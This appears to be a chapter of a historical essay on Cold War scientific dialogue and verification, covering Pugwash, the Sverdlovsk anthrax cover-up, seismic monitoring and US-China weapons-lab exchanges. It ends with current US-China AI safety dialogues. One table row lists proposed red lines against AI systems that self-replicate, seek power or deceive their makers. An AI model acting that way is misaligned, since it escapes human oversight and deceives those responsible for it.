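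Kapitsa had the strongest reputation for independence on the Soviet side. At the meeting he asked good questions, including why Americans praised missiles hidden in submarines but worried about missiles on trucks. He also thought the United States had nuclear rockets in Spain and Lebanon, and the Americans had to correct him. He spent much of his time on the Vietnam War and a coming dollar crisis. Shchukin's questions were closer to those a negotiator would have to answer, presumably because answering them was part of his job.

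The party would not have given Shchukin or Millionshchikov their positions if it had doubted their loyalty, and without those positions they could have done little with what they heard. Kapitsa would have been a better source of candid opinion, but an American who wanted to influence the Soviet government had to talk to people like Shchukin and accept that they might be working on the weapons under discussion.

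## How can outsiders tell whether an adversary's scientists are telling the truth?

An American who argued with Aleksandr Shchukin in Moscow in 1967 had to decide how much of what he heard to believe. Asking what Shchukin would have said if the truth had been different is more useful than judging his manner, since an official may speak frankly despite his loyalty or lie despite seeming friendly.

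A scientist's statement tells outsiders almost nothing if he would have made it whether or not it was true. The Soviet delegates at Baden in 1959, for example, would have followed their directives and demanded an end to nuclear tests whether their government wanted a test ban or only wanted to embarrass Washington. Economists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them, even if they are false.

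A costly signal is an act that harms a deceiver more than it harms an honest party. Suppose a government lets foreign monitors set up their instruments near its nuclear test site. If it is testing in secret, it will probably get caught, but if it has stopped, it gives up only some privacy. By contrast, a lavish banquet shows guests only that the host can afford it, because an honest host pays as much for it as a dishonest one.

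Statements can sometimes be risky for the speaker too. In 1955, Joliot-Curie put his position in the peace movement at risk by refusing to retract his warning about nuclear war. His listeners therefore had much better reason to think he meant it than if he had been repeating the party line.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. An outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival government sincerely wants a test ban. 95% of sincere governments would say they want one, but so would 90% of insincere governments, because it is good publicity. Some sincere governments are too secretive to admit foreign monitors, but 60% would admit them, compared with 5% of insincere governments.

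It is easiest to picture 1,000 such governments, of which 300 are sincere and 700 are not.

| What the outsider observes | Sincere governments that would do this | Insincere governments that would do this | Belief afterwards that the government is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says it wants a test ban | 285 | 630 | 31% |
| It admits monitors | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| It refuses monitors | 120 | 665 | 15% |

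In the first row, 915 governments make the statement and 285 of them (31%) mean it, and the outsider learns hardly anything from it. In the second row, 215 governments admit monitors and 180 of them (84%) are sincere. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely sincere governments are than insincere ones to act this way. They are only slightly more likely to make the statement, but twelve times as likely to admit monitors.

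A statement that delegates could easily make whether or not it was true does not become convincing through repetition. An outsider who heard ten Soviet delegates call for a test ban, and treated each speech as separate evidence, would raise his belief from 30% to about 42%. But if one set of directives produced all ten speeches, they count as a single piece of evidence, and his belief should rise only to 31%.

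### The doctors' account of Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. People usually catch it through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in the spores. The National Security Archive traces the first report abroad to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October.

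When the American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that people had eaten meat from diseased animals. The American government believed that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. If so, the Soviet Union was probably violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons.

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist, had tried for years to discuss the outbreak with Soviet specialists. In June 1986 he asked Martin Kaplan, the secretary general of Pugwash, for help, and Kaplan passed the request to a Soviet ambassador in Geneva. An invitation to Moscow arrived in August. Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB's man in Pugwash, claimed to have helped arrange the trip.

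Meselson spent three days with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and recorded their account in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986). The physicians counted 96 cases and 64 deaths, and blamed a single 29-ton lot of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. They said that workers at the plant had not recorded sterilisation times and had moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows, and that farmers had then illegally sold meat from sick animals. About 30% of the patients worked at one ceramics factory, which the physicians attributed to a delivery of 15 carcasses, at least one of them infected.

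The doctors also showed him fourteen colour photographs from autopsies and said that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case. They gave him an official report from May 1979 and original leaflets warning the public about uninspected meat. They also named an American exchange scientist who had been working in the city at the time, and who later told journalists that he had heard nothing of the outbreak until he got home.

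The doctors gave up little by sharing all this, though it made them look as if they had nothing to hide. The leaflets were genuine warnings from the city authorities about meat, and animals south of the city had died of anthrax. Meselson could check the decisive claims, such as those about the condition of the lungs, only against other material from the same people.

Meselson told the American embassy that the account was plausible. According to the US Embassy in Moscow's *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident and Current Status of Chemical Weapons* (1988), on his next visit he called the explanation completely plausible but said that whether it was truthful was another question. He also asked to see the military laboratory, a request that would have been damaging to grant if the story was false. A Soviet officer agreed to pass on the request but said any visit would have to be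 reciprocal.

That April two of the doctors and a colleague presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson was less guarded in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), published in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter. He wrote that the American version needed careful and objective review and that further Soviet information might remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural.

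He had a scientific reason for doubting the American version. In Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak*, he explained that textbooks gave an incubation period of five to seven days, yet people had fallen ill over six weeks. That seemed to fit bad meat, which can sit in a refrigerator, better than a passing cloud of spores. He had also noticed that four of the affected villages lay in a straight line, but thought a highway might explain it.

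Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, told the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that he and his colleagues had understood at once that the meat story was "utter nonsense" (*Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*). They still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB officers took the medical records from his office.

### The map of the victims

The evidence came out only as the Soviet system was collapsing. Russian newspapers began to question the official story in 1990. In May 1992, one of them quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted a military cause. Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers started work in the city the next month.

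The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, names on gravestones, and notes from 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives. She wanted to know where the victims had been during the day, because the Soviet doctors had mostly told Meselson where the victims lived.

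The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients. When it mapped these patients by probable daytime location, 57 fell within a strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19, to the edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived inside the strip. Beyond the city, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

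The team dated the exposure from five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve training at an army base inside it. One man's diary showed that the course began on Monday, 2 April. The first patients fell ill two days later. Weather records from the local airport, which the team obtained from an archive in Colorado, showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday but seldom during the rest of April.

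The team concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, which explained why some people became ill so much later. Meanwhile, the pathologists who had carried out the autopsies had published evidence that the victims inhaled the spores. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarises this evidence, which contradicted what the doctors had told Meselson about the lungs.

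A Russian official objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels. They calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres, the dose at the cloud's centre fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four. They could not explain why no patient was younger than 24.

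The map showed where the spores came from, but not what the laboratory was doing with them or why they escaped. The team estimated that the release could have been as small as a few milligrams. A later review, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, attributes the release to a misunderstanding about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning, and reports that the anthrax was for use in missiles.

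It is also unclear which of the doctors knew their account was false. One of the four, Olga Yampolskaya, co-authored the 1994 paper. Petr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had led the Soviet presentation, supplied documents on the livestock deaths. The contacts that misled Meselson in 1986 therefore helped him find the truth once he could visit Sverdlovsk and people there could talk.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

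The same summer Meselson heard about the tainted meat, other Soviet scientists made a claim that Americans could check. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined and suggested the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, thought a credible third party might verify the pause in Soviet nuclear testing. On 28 May 1986 the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to jointly run three seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and three around the American test site in Nevada. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification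 Project* (1987), the physicist Thomas Cochran, who negotiated the agreement, recalls that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks.

American seismologists opened the first station on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. They began with portable instruments on the surface, followed by permanent ones in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there was less noise from wind and machinery.

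The seismologists chose instruments that could record unusually high frequencies because a government might try to hide a test by setting it off during an earthquake, and an earthquake's signal is strongest at low frequencies. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes a case from September 1979, when a Norwegian array recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake hid the test's signal in the lower frequency band, but the signal was clear in the higher one.

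This method would work inside the Soviet Union only if high-frequency waves travelled well through the rock there. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) includes an encouraging early recording of an earthquake 626 kilometres away, with a clear signal up to at least 30 vibrations a second. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity (Cochran, *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1989).

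The seismic station project was as state-directed as anything in Pugwash's history. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved it in *On building seismic stations* (1986), on the day the first station opened. The Committee told the party's propaganda department to promote the project, ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda*, and asked for a television report featuring the American scientists. The party had done much the same for the first Pugwash conference in 1957, but this time the Americans had their own instruments in the ground.

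One of the project's seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science, but he thought the experiments were worth doing anyway. He was right, because a seismogram is equally informative whatever the host's reasons for allowing it.

### What the stations proved

The first recordings showed earthquakes but no nuclear tests. They covered only the last months of the testing pause, which had begun almost a year before the Americans arrived, so they provided no evidence about earlier tests. Three stations also could not cover the whole country. Cochran cited an estimate that verifying a ban on all tests above one kiloton would require about 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, if the Soviets tried to muffle their explosions in underground caverns.

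How much the project revealed about Soviet intentions depends on what Soviet leaders risked or gave up by allowing it. Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who had helped him find partners, that hard-liners in the Politburo fiercely opposed admitting foreigners. In *Citizen Scientist* (2019), von Hippel and Kurokawa recount that Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is second-hand and does not fit easily with the Central Committee's formal approval. If the story is true, the project, which was the strongest Soviet signal of the period, went ahead partly by accident.

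However, the Soviet government had already stopped testing, so the seismometers had little to detect that summer. A government that wanted only publicity might have admitted monitors during such a pause. If 30% of insincere governments would do so, instead of the 5% in the worked example, admitting monitors would raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the government is sincere to only 46%.

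Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States refused to join his moratorium. From then on, a military officer flew to each station a few days before a Soviet test and sealed the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations down about half the time. Cochran argued that this did not defeat the stations' purpose, which was to detect secret tests rather than announced ones. His defence is only partly convincing, because a station that is off cannot detect a secret test either.

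The American government was less welcoming than the Soviet one. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring technique. The Soviet seismologists reached Nevada about two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

The stations had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests for a year, although the measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits the project with persuading several moderate House members that Soviet attitudes had changed. Meanwhile, Rotblat and the Pugwash president, Dorothy Hodgkin, were helping to organise a group of British seismologists to join the project.

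### Arguments, secrets and intentions

Dialogue works best on technical reasoning, because a listener can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. Artsimovich objected that the headquarters holding the combination to Donald Brennan's lock would become a target, and this was a good objection whatever instructions he had been given. Data from a shared instrument are almost as easy to check, if both sides know how it works and can see the recordings.

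Questioning a scientist cannot confirm a claim about secret facts, such as General Talensky's remark about mobile missiles. The Sverdlovsk doctors gave detailed, consistent answers for three days, but this did not show that their account was true. A scientist may also honestly repeat his government's lie, so judging his character correctly is not enough. Even some technical disputes depend on secret facts, as the quarrel over inspections in 1962 and 1963 did.

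Intentions are even harder to judge, because they can change after an honest conversation. The Soviet scientists who talked to Jerome Wiesner in 1960 may have been sincere about a test ban, regardless of what their government did the next year. An outsider can look for acts that require a real sacrifice, as in the worked example, but these only make sincerity more likely.

### The limits of verification

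Verification can produce false alarms. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration later declared a "likely violation" by Moscow. Its estimates of Soviet yields were too high because the rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal at a distance. Cochran told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990) that later evidence showed the Soviets had kept to the limit. Washington's suspicions were right about Sverdlovsk but wrong about the test limit, so suspicion was no more reliable than trust.

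Better measurements reduce such errors but do not remove them. In 1974, an explosion measured at 150 kilotons could have had an actual yield anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. By 1990, according to Cochran, stations inside the Soviet Union had helped reduce the uncertainty to about 15%. Very small explosions are still hard to assess, and von Hippel and colleagues call the seismic evidence for recent American accusations against China ambiguous.

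Inspectors can also answer the wrong question. In 1987 Velikhov took an American delegation to a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington said violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The visitors could see that it was unsuited to directing a missile defence and must be for early warning. But the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

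Nuclear tests are unusually easy to check, because a large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Work on pathogens or an AI system may leave no comparable trace outside the building. Outsiders detected the work at the Sverdlovsk laboratory only because of an accident that killed at least 66 people, and they still needed fifteen years, a change of government and the help of the victims' families to prove it.

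A government can also demand better verification to avoid an agreement. Frank Gaffney, who had worked on nuclear policy in Reagan's Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that the more time people wasted on irrelevant monitoring techniques, the easier it would be to stave off a complete test ban.

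## What did earlier scientific dialogue with China show?

China also took part in the first Pugwash conferences, and its officials managed their scientists much as Moscow did. The main Chinese participant was Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University with a 1928 doctorate from the California Institute of Technology. In *Minding the Gap* (2020), a chapter in Kraft and Sachse's collection, the historian Gordon Barrett reports that foreign affairs officials selected and prepared Zhou for the conferences he attended between 1957 and 1960, and debriefed him afterwards.

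Zhou met the premier, Zhou Enlai, before the first conference, and afterwards wrote confidential reports for the Foreign Ministry about his conversations and the scientists he had talked to. But according to Wu's (2023) review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, Zhou talked to people without minders or translators, whereas the Soviet participants had Vladimir Pavlichenko. Barrett's *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022) suggests that a scientist abroad had some control over how a conversation went and what he later reported about it. It is unclear how much Zhou used this control, because the available sources reveal little about what Chinese scientists privately wanted.

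A scientist who stayed in China could have even less say. In 1955 Russell and Joliot-Curie each wrote to the geologist Li Siguang about the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Foreign Ministry officials discussed the matter for months without Li, who was ill, and drafted replies in his name, but Russell never got an answer.

### Why China left

Senior party officials wanted the Chinese participants to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and show solidarity with the Soviet Union, as Barrett found in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018). In 1960 they may also have hoped to open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

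By then they had largely lost interest in Pugwash itself. In September 1960 officials in Beijing concluded that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain dominated it, and that other international organisations were easier to influence. Zhou endorsed this view in October, though Barrett suspects he was following the political mood. Zhou still led a delegation to Moscow the next month, because his government wanted to keep up the appearance of an alliance that was falling apart. After that Beijing stopped answering invitations.

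The scientists' break with Cyrus Eaton, which was supposed to make Pugwash respectable in America, had hurt its reputation in China. Officials in Beijing liked Eaton for remarks such as his attack on American policy towards China when he received the Lenin Prize, and in 1962 they were still citing the break as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

### Hodgkin, Zhou and the CERN canteen

Dorothy Hodgkin, the Oxford chemist who became Pugwash president in 1975, kept up much of the contact during the next 25 years. She had first visited China in 1959. Her husband worked for President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, and through him she had access to Huang Hua, the Chinese ambassador there. In 1965 she and Alexander Rich planned a small meeting in Ghana between Chinese and Western scientists, without using the Pugwash name. Nkrumah liked the idea and Huang did not reject it, but a coup removed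 Nkrumah in February 1966. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed even without the coup, because the Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Chinese bomb.

Writing to Zhou personally did not bypass the officials because, as Barrett points out, any letter to him from abroad was automatically an official matter. When Hodgkin urged him to come to the 1977 conference, Zhou answered that he was too busy repairing the damage the recently defeated radicals had done to education, in the same phrases he had been using in newspaper articles.

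Moscow then tried to turn Pugwash against China. In February 1979 Chinese troops invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Moisei Markov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash group, urged the movement's leaders to appeal directly to the Chinese government. He added that the ideology of China's leaders "utterly contradicts" the ideas of Pugwash. Hodgkin, Feld and Martin Kaplan did not want to be used in the quarrel, so they proposed a meeting of scientists from the countries involved. The meeting never took place, because the Vietnamese ambassador in Paris wanted Chinese troops to withdraw first and Zhou would discuss only Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia.

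That July Zhou visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Kaplan arranged to run into him in the canteen. Zhou drew him aside, supposedly to explain that he had no time to meet, and they talked for less than eight minutes. He said that returning now would cause great difficulties for Pugwash and the host country, but that China might come back soon to one of the large conferences. In the meantime he suggested private conversations at physics meetings.

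Zhou explained his government's position without criticising it. But he was franker than he had been in his letters, and Kaplan wrote a summary for his colleagues soon afterwards. That makes the summary better evidence of what a supervised scientist would say in private than Rotblat's story about Topchiev, which Rotblat told decades later.

China returned in 1985, at the conference in Campinas, Brazil, as part of a large state campaign to present itself as peaceful. Zhou led a delegation that included a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and a representative of an organisation tied to the party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy also sent an observer. Zhou's speech mostly stated Chinese policy, but this time the relationship lasted. He joined the Pugwash Council and helped to organise the 1991 conference in Beijing.

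### Talks with the bomb designers

By then the US National Academy of Sciences was also talking to the people who had built the Chinese bomb. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, chaired its arms control committee, which had met Soviet scientists privately during Sakharov's exile. He was well placed to approach the Chinese because he was advising their government on a particle collider in Beijing. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, uses Panofsky's diary to describe a meeting in Beijing on 23 May 1988. Panofsky and an American student who took notes met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

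Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, stayed away. But Panofsky's friend T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, had known Zhu since at least 1946, when the Nationalist government sent both men to the United States hoping they would learn to make atomic bombs. Lee arranged a lunch for the following day, and Zhu promised to do his best.

Six Chinese specialists met Panofsky's committee that October. One of them, Hu Side, recalled in 2012 that Zhu had needed permission from the Central Military Commission, the highest military authority. During the talks the specialists reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. At the closing banquet Panofsky began to tell Zhu about the discussions and thought he was not interested in the details, which Zhu had presumably heard already.

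This was closer supervision than the Soviet directives of 1958, which the Academy wrote before the delegates left home. The talks were still of some use. When the Americans discussed banning tests above 10 kilotons, Hu objected that the hardest part of a hydrogen bomb to perfect is the fission bomb that sets it off, which usually yields less than 10 kilotons. The Americans could judge this argument for themselves. Chinese participants also indicated in private that their government was relaxing its conditions for joining arms control talks. But at the May meeting, where Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine, nobody had openly questioned Chinese policy.

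The weapons scientists had practical reasons to take part. In 1963 Zhu had called the partial test ban "a big scam" in a report, and had recommended learning to test underground. In 1986 the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping overruled the heads of the weapons programme and ended atmospheric tests. Wang thinks Zhu and his colleagues expected pressure for a complete ban and wanted to know what was coming.

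China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Wang suggests that the dialogue may have helped, but the evidence is as inconclusive as it is for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. For example, the physicist He Zuoxiu and the Chinese government both gave up their support for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which Panofsky had argued against. But He Zuoxiu said he had changed his mind because of the danger of radioactive pollution, not because of Panofsky.

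The talks stopped after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. They resumed in California in October 1991, when Zhu returned to the United States for the first time since 1950. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* page still lists the dialogue with China as in progress.

### Exchanges between the weapons laboratories

Chinese physicists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1970s, usually to see its basic research. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and promoted the exchanges, so he is also defending his own record.

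He describes a 1982 visit to China's nuclear test site by Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. With his hosts' permission, Agnew took home rock samples for American seismologists to analyse. The Chinese asked him for help with electronic locks for nuclear weapons, like the one Donald Brennan had sketched for Artsimovich twenty years earlier, but American officials refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1990 five more Americans visited the site. Three of them worked with American intelligence, and the Chinese apparently knew it. Some Western participants had worried about a similar connection in Pavlichenko's case.

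The formal programme began in July 1994, when the State Department asked for contacts between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Washington kept tight control. Prindle (1998), who managed the China projects at Sandia National Laboratories, describes in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* an oversight group from six government bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Government officials did not take part in the exchanges, and the Americans sent no money to China. The Chinese scientists also called themselves unofficial, although the military's science commission funded them and gave final approval.

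The main project covered protecting and accounting for nuclear material, so that a country knows how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has, where it is and who can get to it. In the summer of 1998 the two sides equipped a vault near Beijing as a demonstration. The Chinese supplied the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Other projects covered nuclear export controls and modelling the atmosphere to help verify the test ban. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend a workshop on export controls.

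The Chinese turned down an American proposal to record the tremors from mining explosions in both countries, which would have helped analysts distinguish such explosions from nuclear tests. One institute said the work was outside its field, and another feared that outsiders could use the data to work out the size of past Chinese tests. The refusal was only weak evidence of bad faith, since honest governments also keep secrets.

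A visit in October 1994 shows how little friendly conversation could reveal. Hecker took four colleagues to the weapons academy in Mianyang, where he found the Chinese scientists candid and willing to discuss even Tiananmen. They told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. He did not know that their academy carried out a test that week. According to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, the test was for advanced warheads that would eventually allow China to put several on one missile. The safety explanation was incomplete, though it was true of at least one later test, in 1996.

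### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously in December, according to the Congressional Research Service, and released a declassified version in May 1999.

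The committee said China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. It also accused China of using the scientific exchanges to obtain secrets, as Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) recounts. The evidence for the two charges differed greatly.

The first charge was partly right. In 1995 a Chinese informant approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China knew details of the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The Arms Control Association reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman denied everything,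 saying China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country".

The timing counts against the second charge. The informant came forward in 1995, and the laboratory programme held its first workshops in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been the source of what he brought. The timing does not rule out the earlier visits, which had been going on since the 1970s.

Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation published the main rebuttal, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). It argues that some of the committee's facts were wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted. Marco Di Capua wrote the chapter on the exchanges. In his summary of it, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, he objects to the suggestion that weapons scientists had met without supervision, since elaborate controls had been in place from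 the start.

Controls make a leak less likely but cannot rule one out. The critics were also hardly neutral, since Panofsky had started the National Academy's talks with China and Michael May, who edited the Stanford volume, had taken part in them. Even the Jeremiah panel included Richard Garwin, another member of the 1988 delegation. The panel's report is nevertheless the most persuasive of these documents, because the panel confirmed the espionage and still advised the government to assess the value of the laboratory contacts before giving them up.

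Few people in Washington listened. In March 1999 the *New York Times* had reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying, but had him held in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

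### Who broke off, and what it cost

American officials and members of Congress strongly discouraged further contact, but it was the Chinese government that ended it. By January 2004 both Hu Side and the head of the American agency responsible for the weapons laboratories wanted to resume contact. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was prepared to call it legal but not beneficial.

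Hu told Hecker that Qian insisted because the Chinese media had spread the American accusations and convinced many people that the country's most celebrated weapons scientists had copied stolen designs. Even relatives and friends seemed to believe it. The accusations were aimed mostly at American politicians and laboratories, but they also humiliated the Chinese who favoured contact.

The Americans lost one of their few ways of learning about the Chinese weapons programme, along with early discussions of how to verify a test ban and prevent accidents. In 1994 Hecker's team had suspected that Chinese warheads lacked a basic safeguard against a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside went off by accident, but they never got the chance to work on the problem with the Chinese designers.

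Cooperation with Chinese civilian institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for instance, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. Hecker contradicts himself on whether the weapons complex also benefited. He writes in one place that the Americans cannot be sure how much it adopted, and in another that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is safer, since the Americans had lost direct contact with the people who would know.

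Hecker also gives the critics a better argument than theft. He believes the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research, and that they later rebuilt their own weapons academy along similar lines. None of that was secret, so no security rule would have stopped it. Yet China did most of the rebuilding after 1999, and ending the American exchanges did not isolate its weapons scientists, who had been working with Russian ones since the early 1990s.

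Semi-official talks on nuclear policy continued, with mixed results. Roberts (2020) reports in *Taking Stock* that a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on them over 15 years and stopped funding them in 2019, as fewer Chinese took part and Beijing still refused an official dialogue. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists describes a later meeting in Shanghai where one Chinese expert said it was too late to avoid an arms race. Senior officials received a summary of the participants' views, and the analyst thinks it probably contributed to China's decision to suspend official talks.

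The Chinese party-state controlled who took part about as firmly as the Soviet one did, but it was quicker to leave. Soviet scientists kept attending Pugwash through the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, whereas China withdrew from Pugwash in 1960 and cut off contact with the American laboratories in 1999. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union would have lost its seats on the Continuing Committee by leaving, while China had no seats in 1960.

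## Are today's US–China AI safety exchanges open to the same charge?

The charge against Pugwash applies only partly to today's exchanges, in which US and Chinese specialists discuss how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The Chinese specialists often have close ties to their government, but no instructions to them like the Soviet directives of 1958 have come to light. Unlike Senator Dodd, critics in Washington worry less about who the Chinese scientists are than about Beijing using the talks to stall.

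### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The series that most resembles Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account, four computer scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings, and participants sign a joint statement at each one.

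| Meeting | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for AI safety authorities, evidence from developers that their systems are safe, and research on verification |
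| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing of advanced models, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts by states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The participants have compared themselves to Cold War scientists. In Beijing they wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, credits Pugwash with influence on five arms control agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the known documents can't support a claim that strong.

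Gardels also hoped that "disinterested scientists" could counterbalance the people developing AI for profit. But the Venice signatories included the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic.

A Soviet physicist could attend a Pugwash conference without signing anything, because the Continuing Committee issued the statements. IDAIS, by contrast, publishes a list of signatories, so a Chinese scientist who signs must expect his university and his government to read what he has endorsed.

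### Brookings and Tsinghua

A quieter series of meetings, on AI in national security, has run since 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from the spring of 2024, describes regular meetings in neutral countries, funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. By then the two teams had agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

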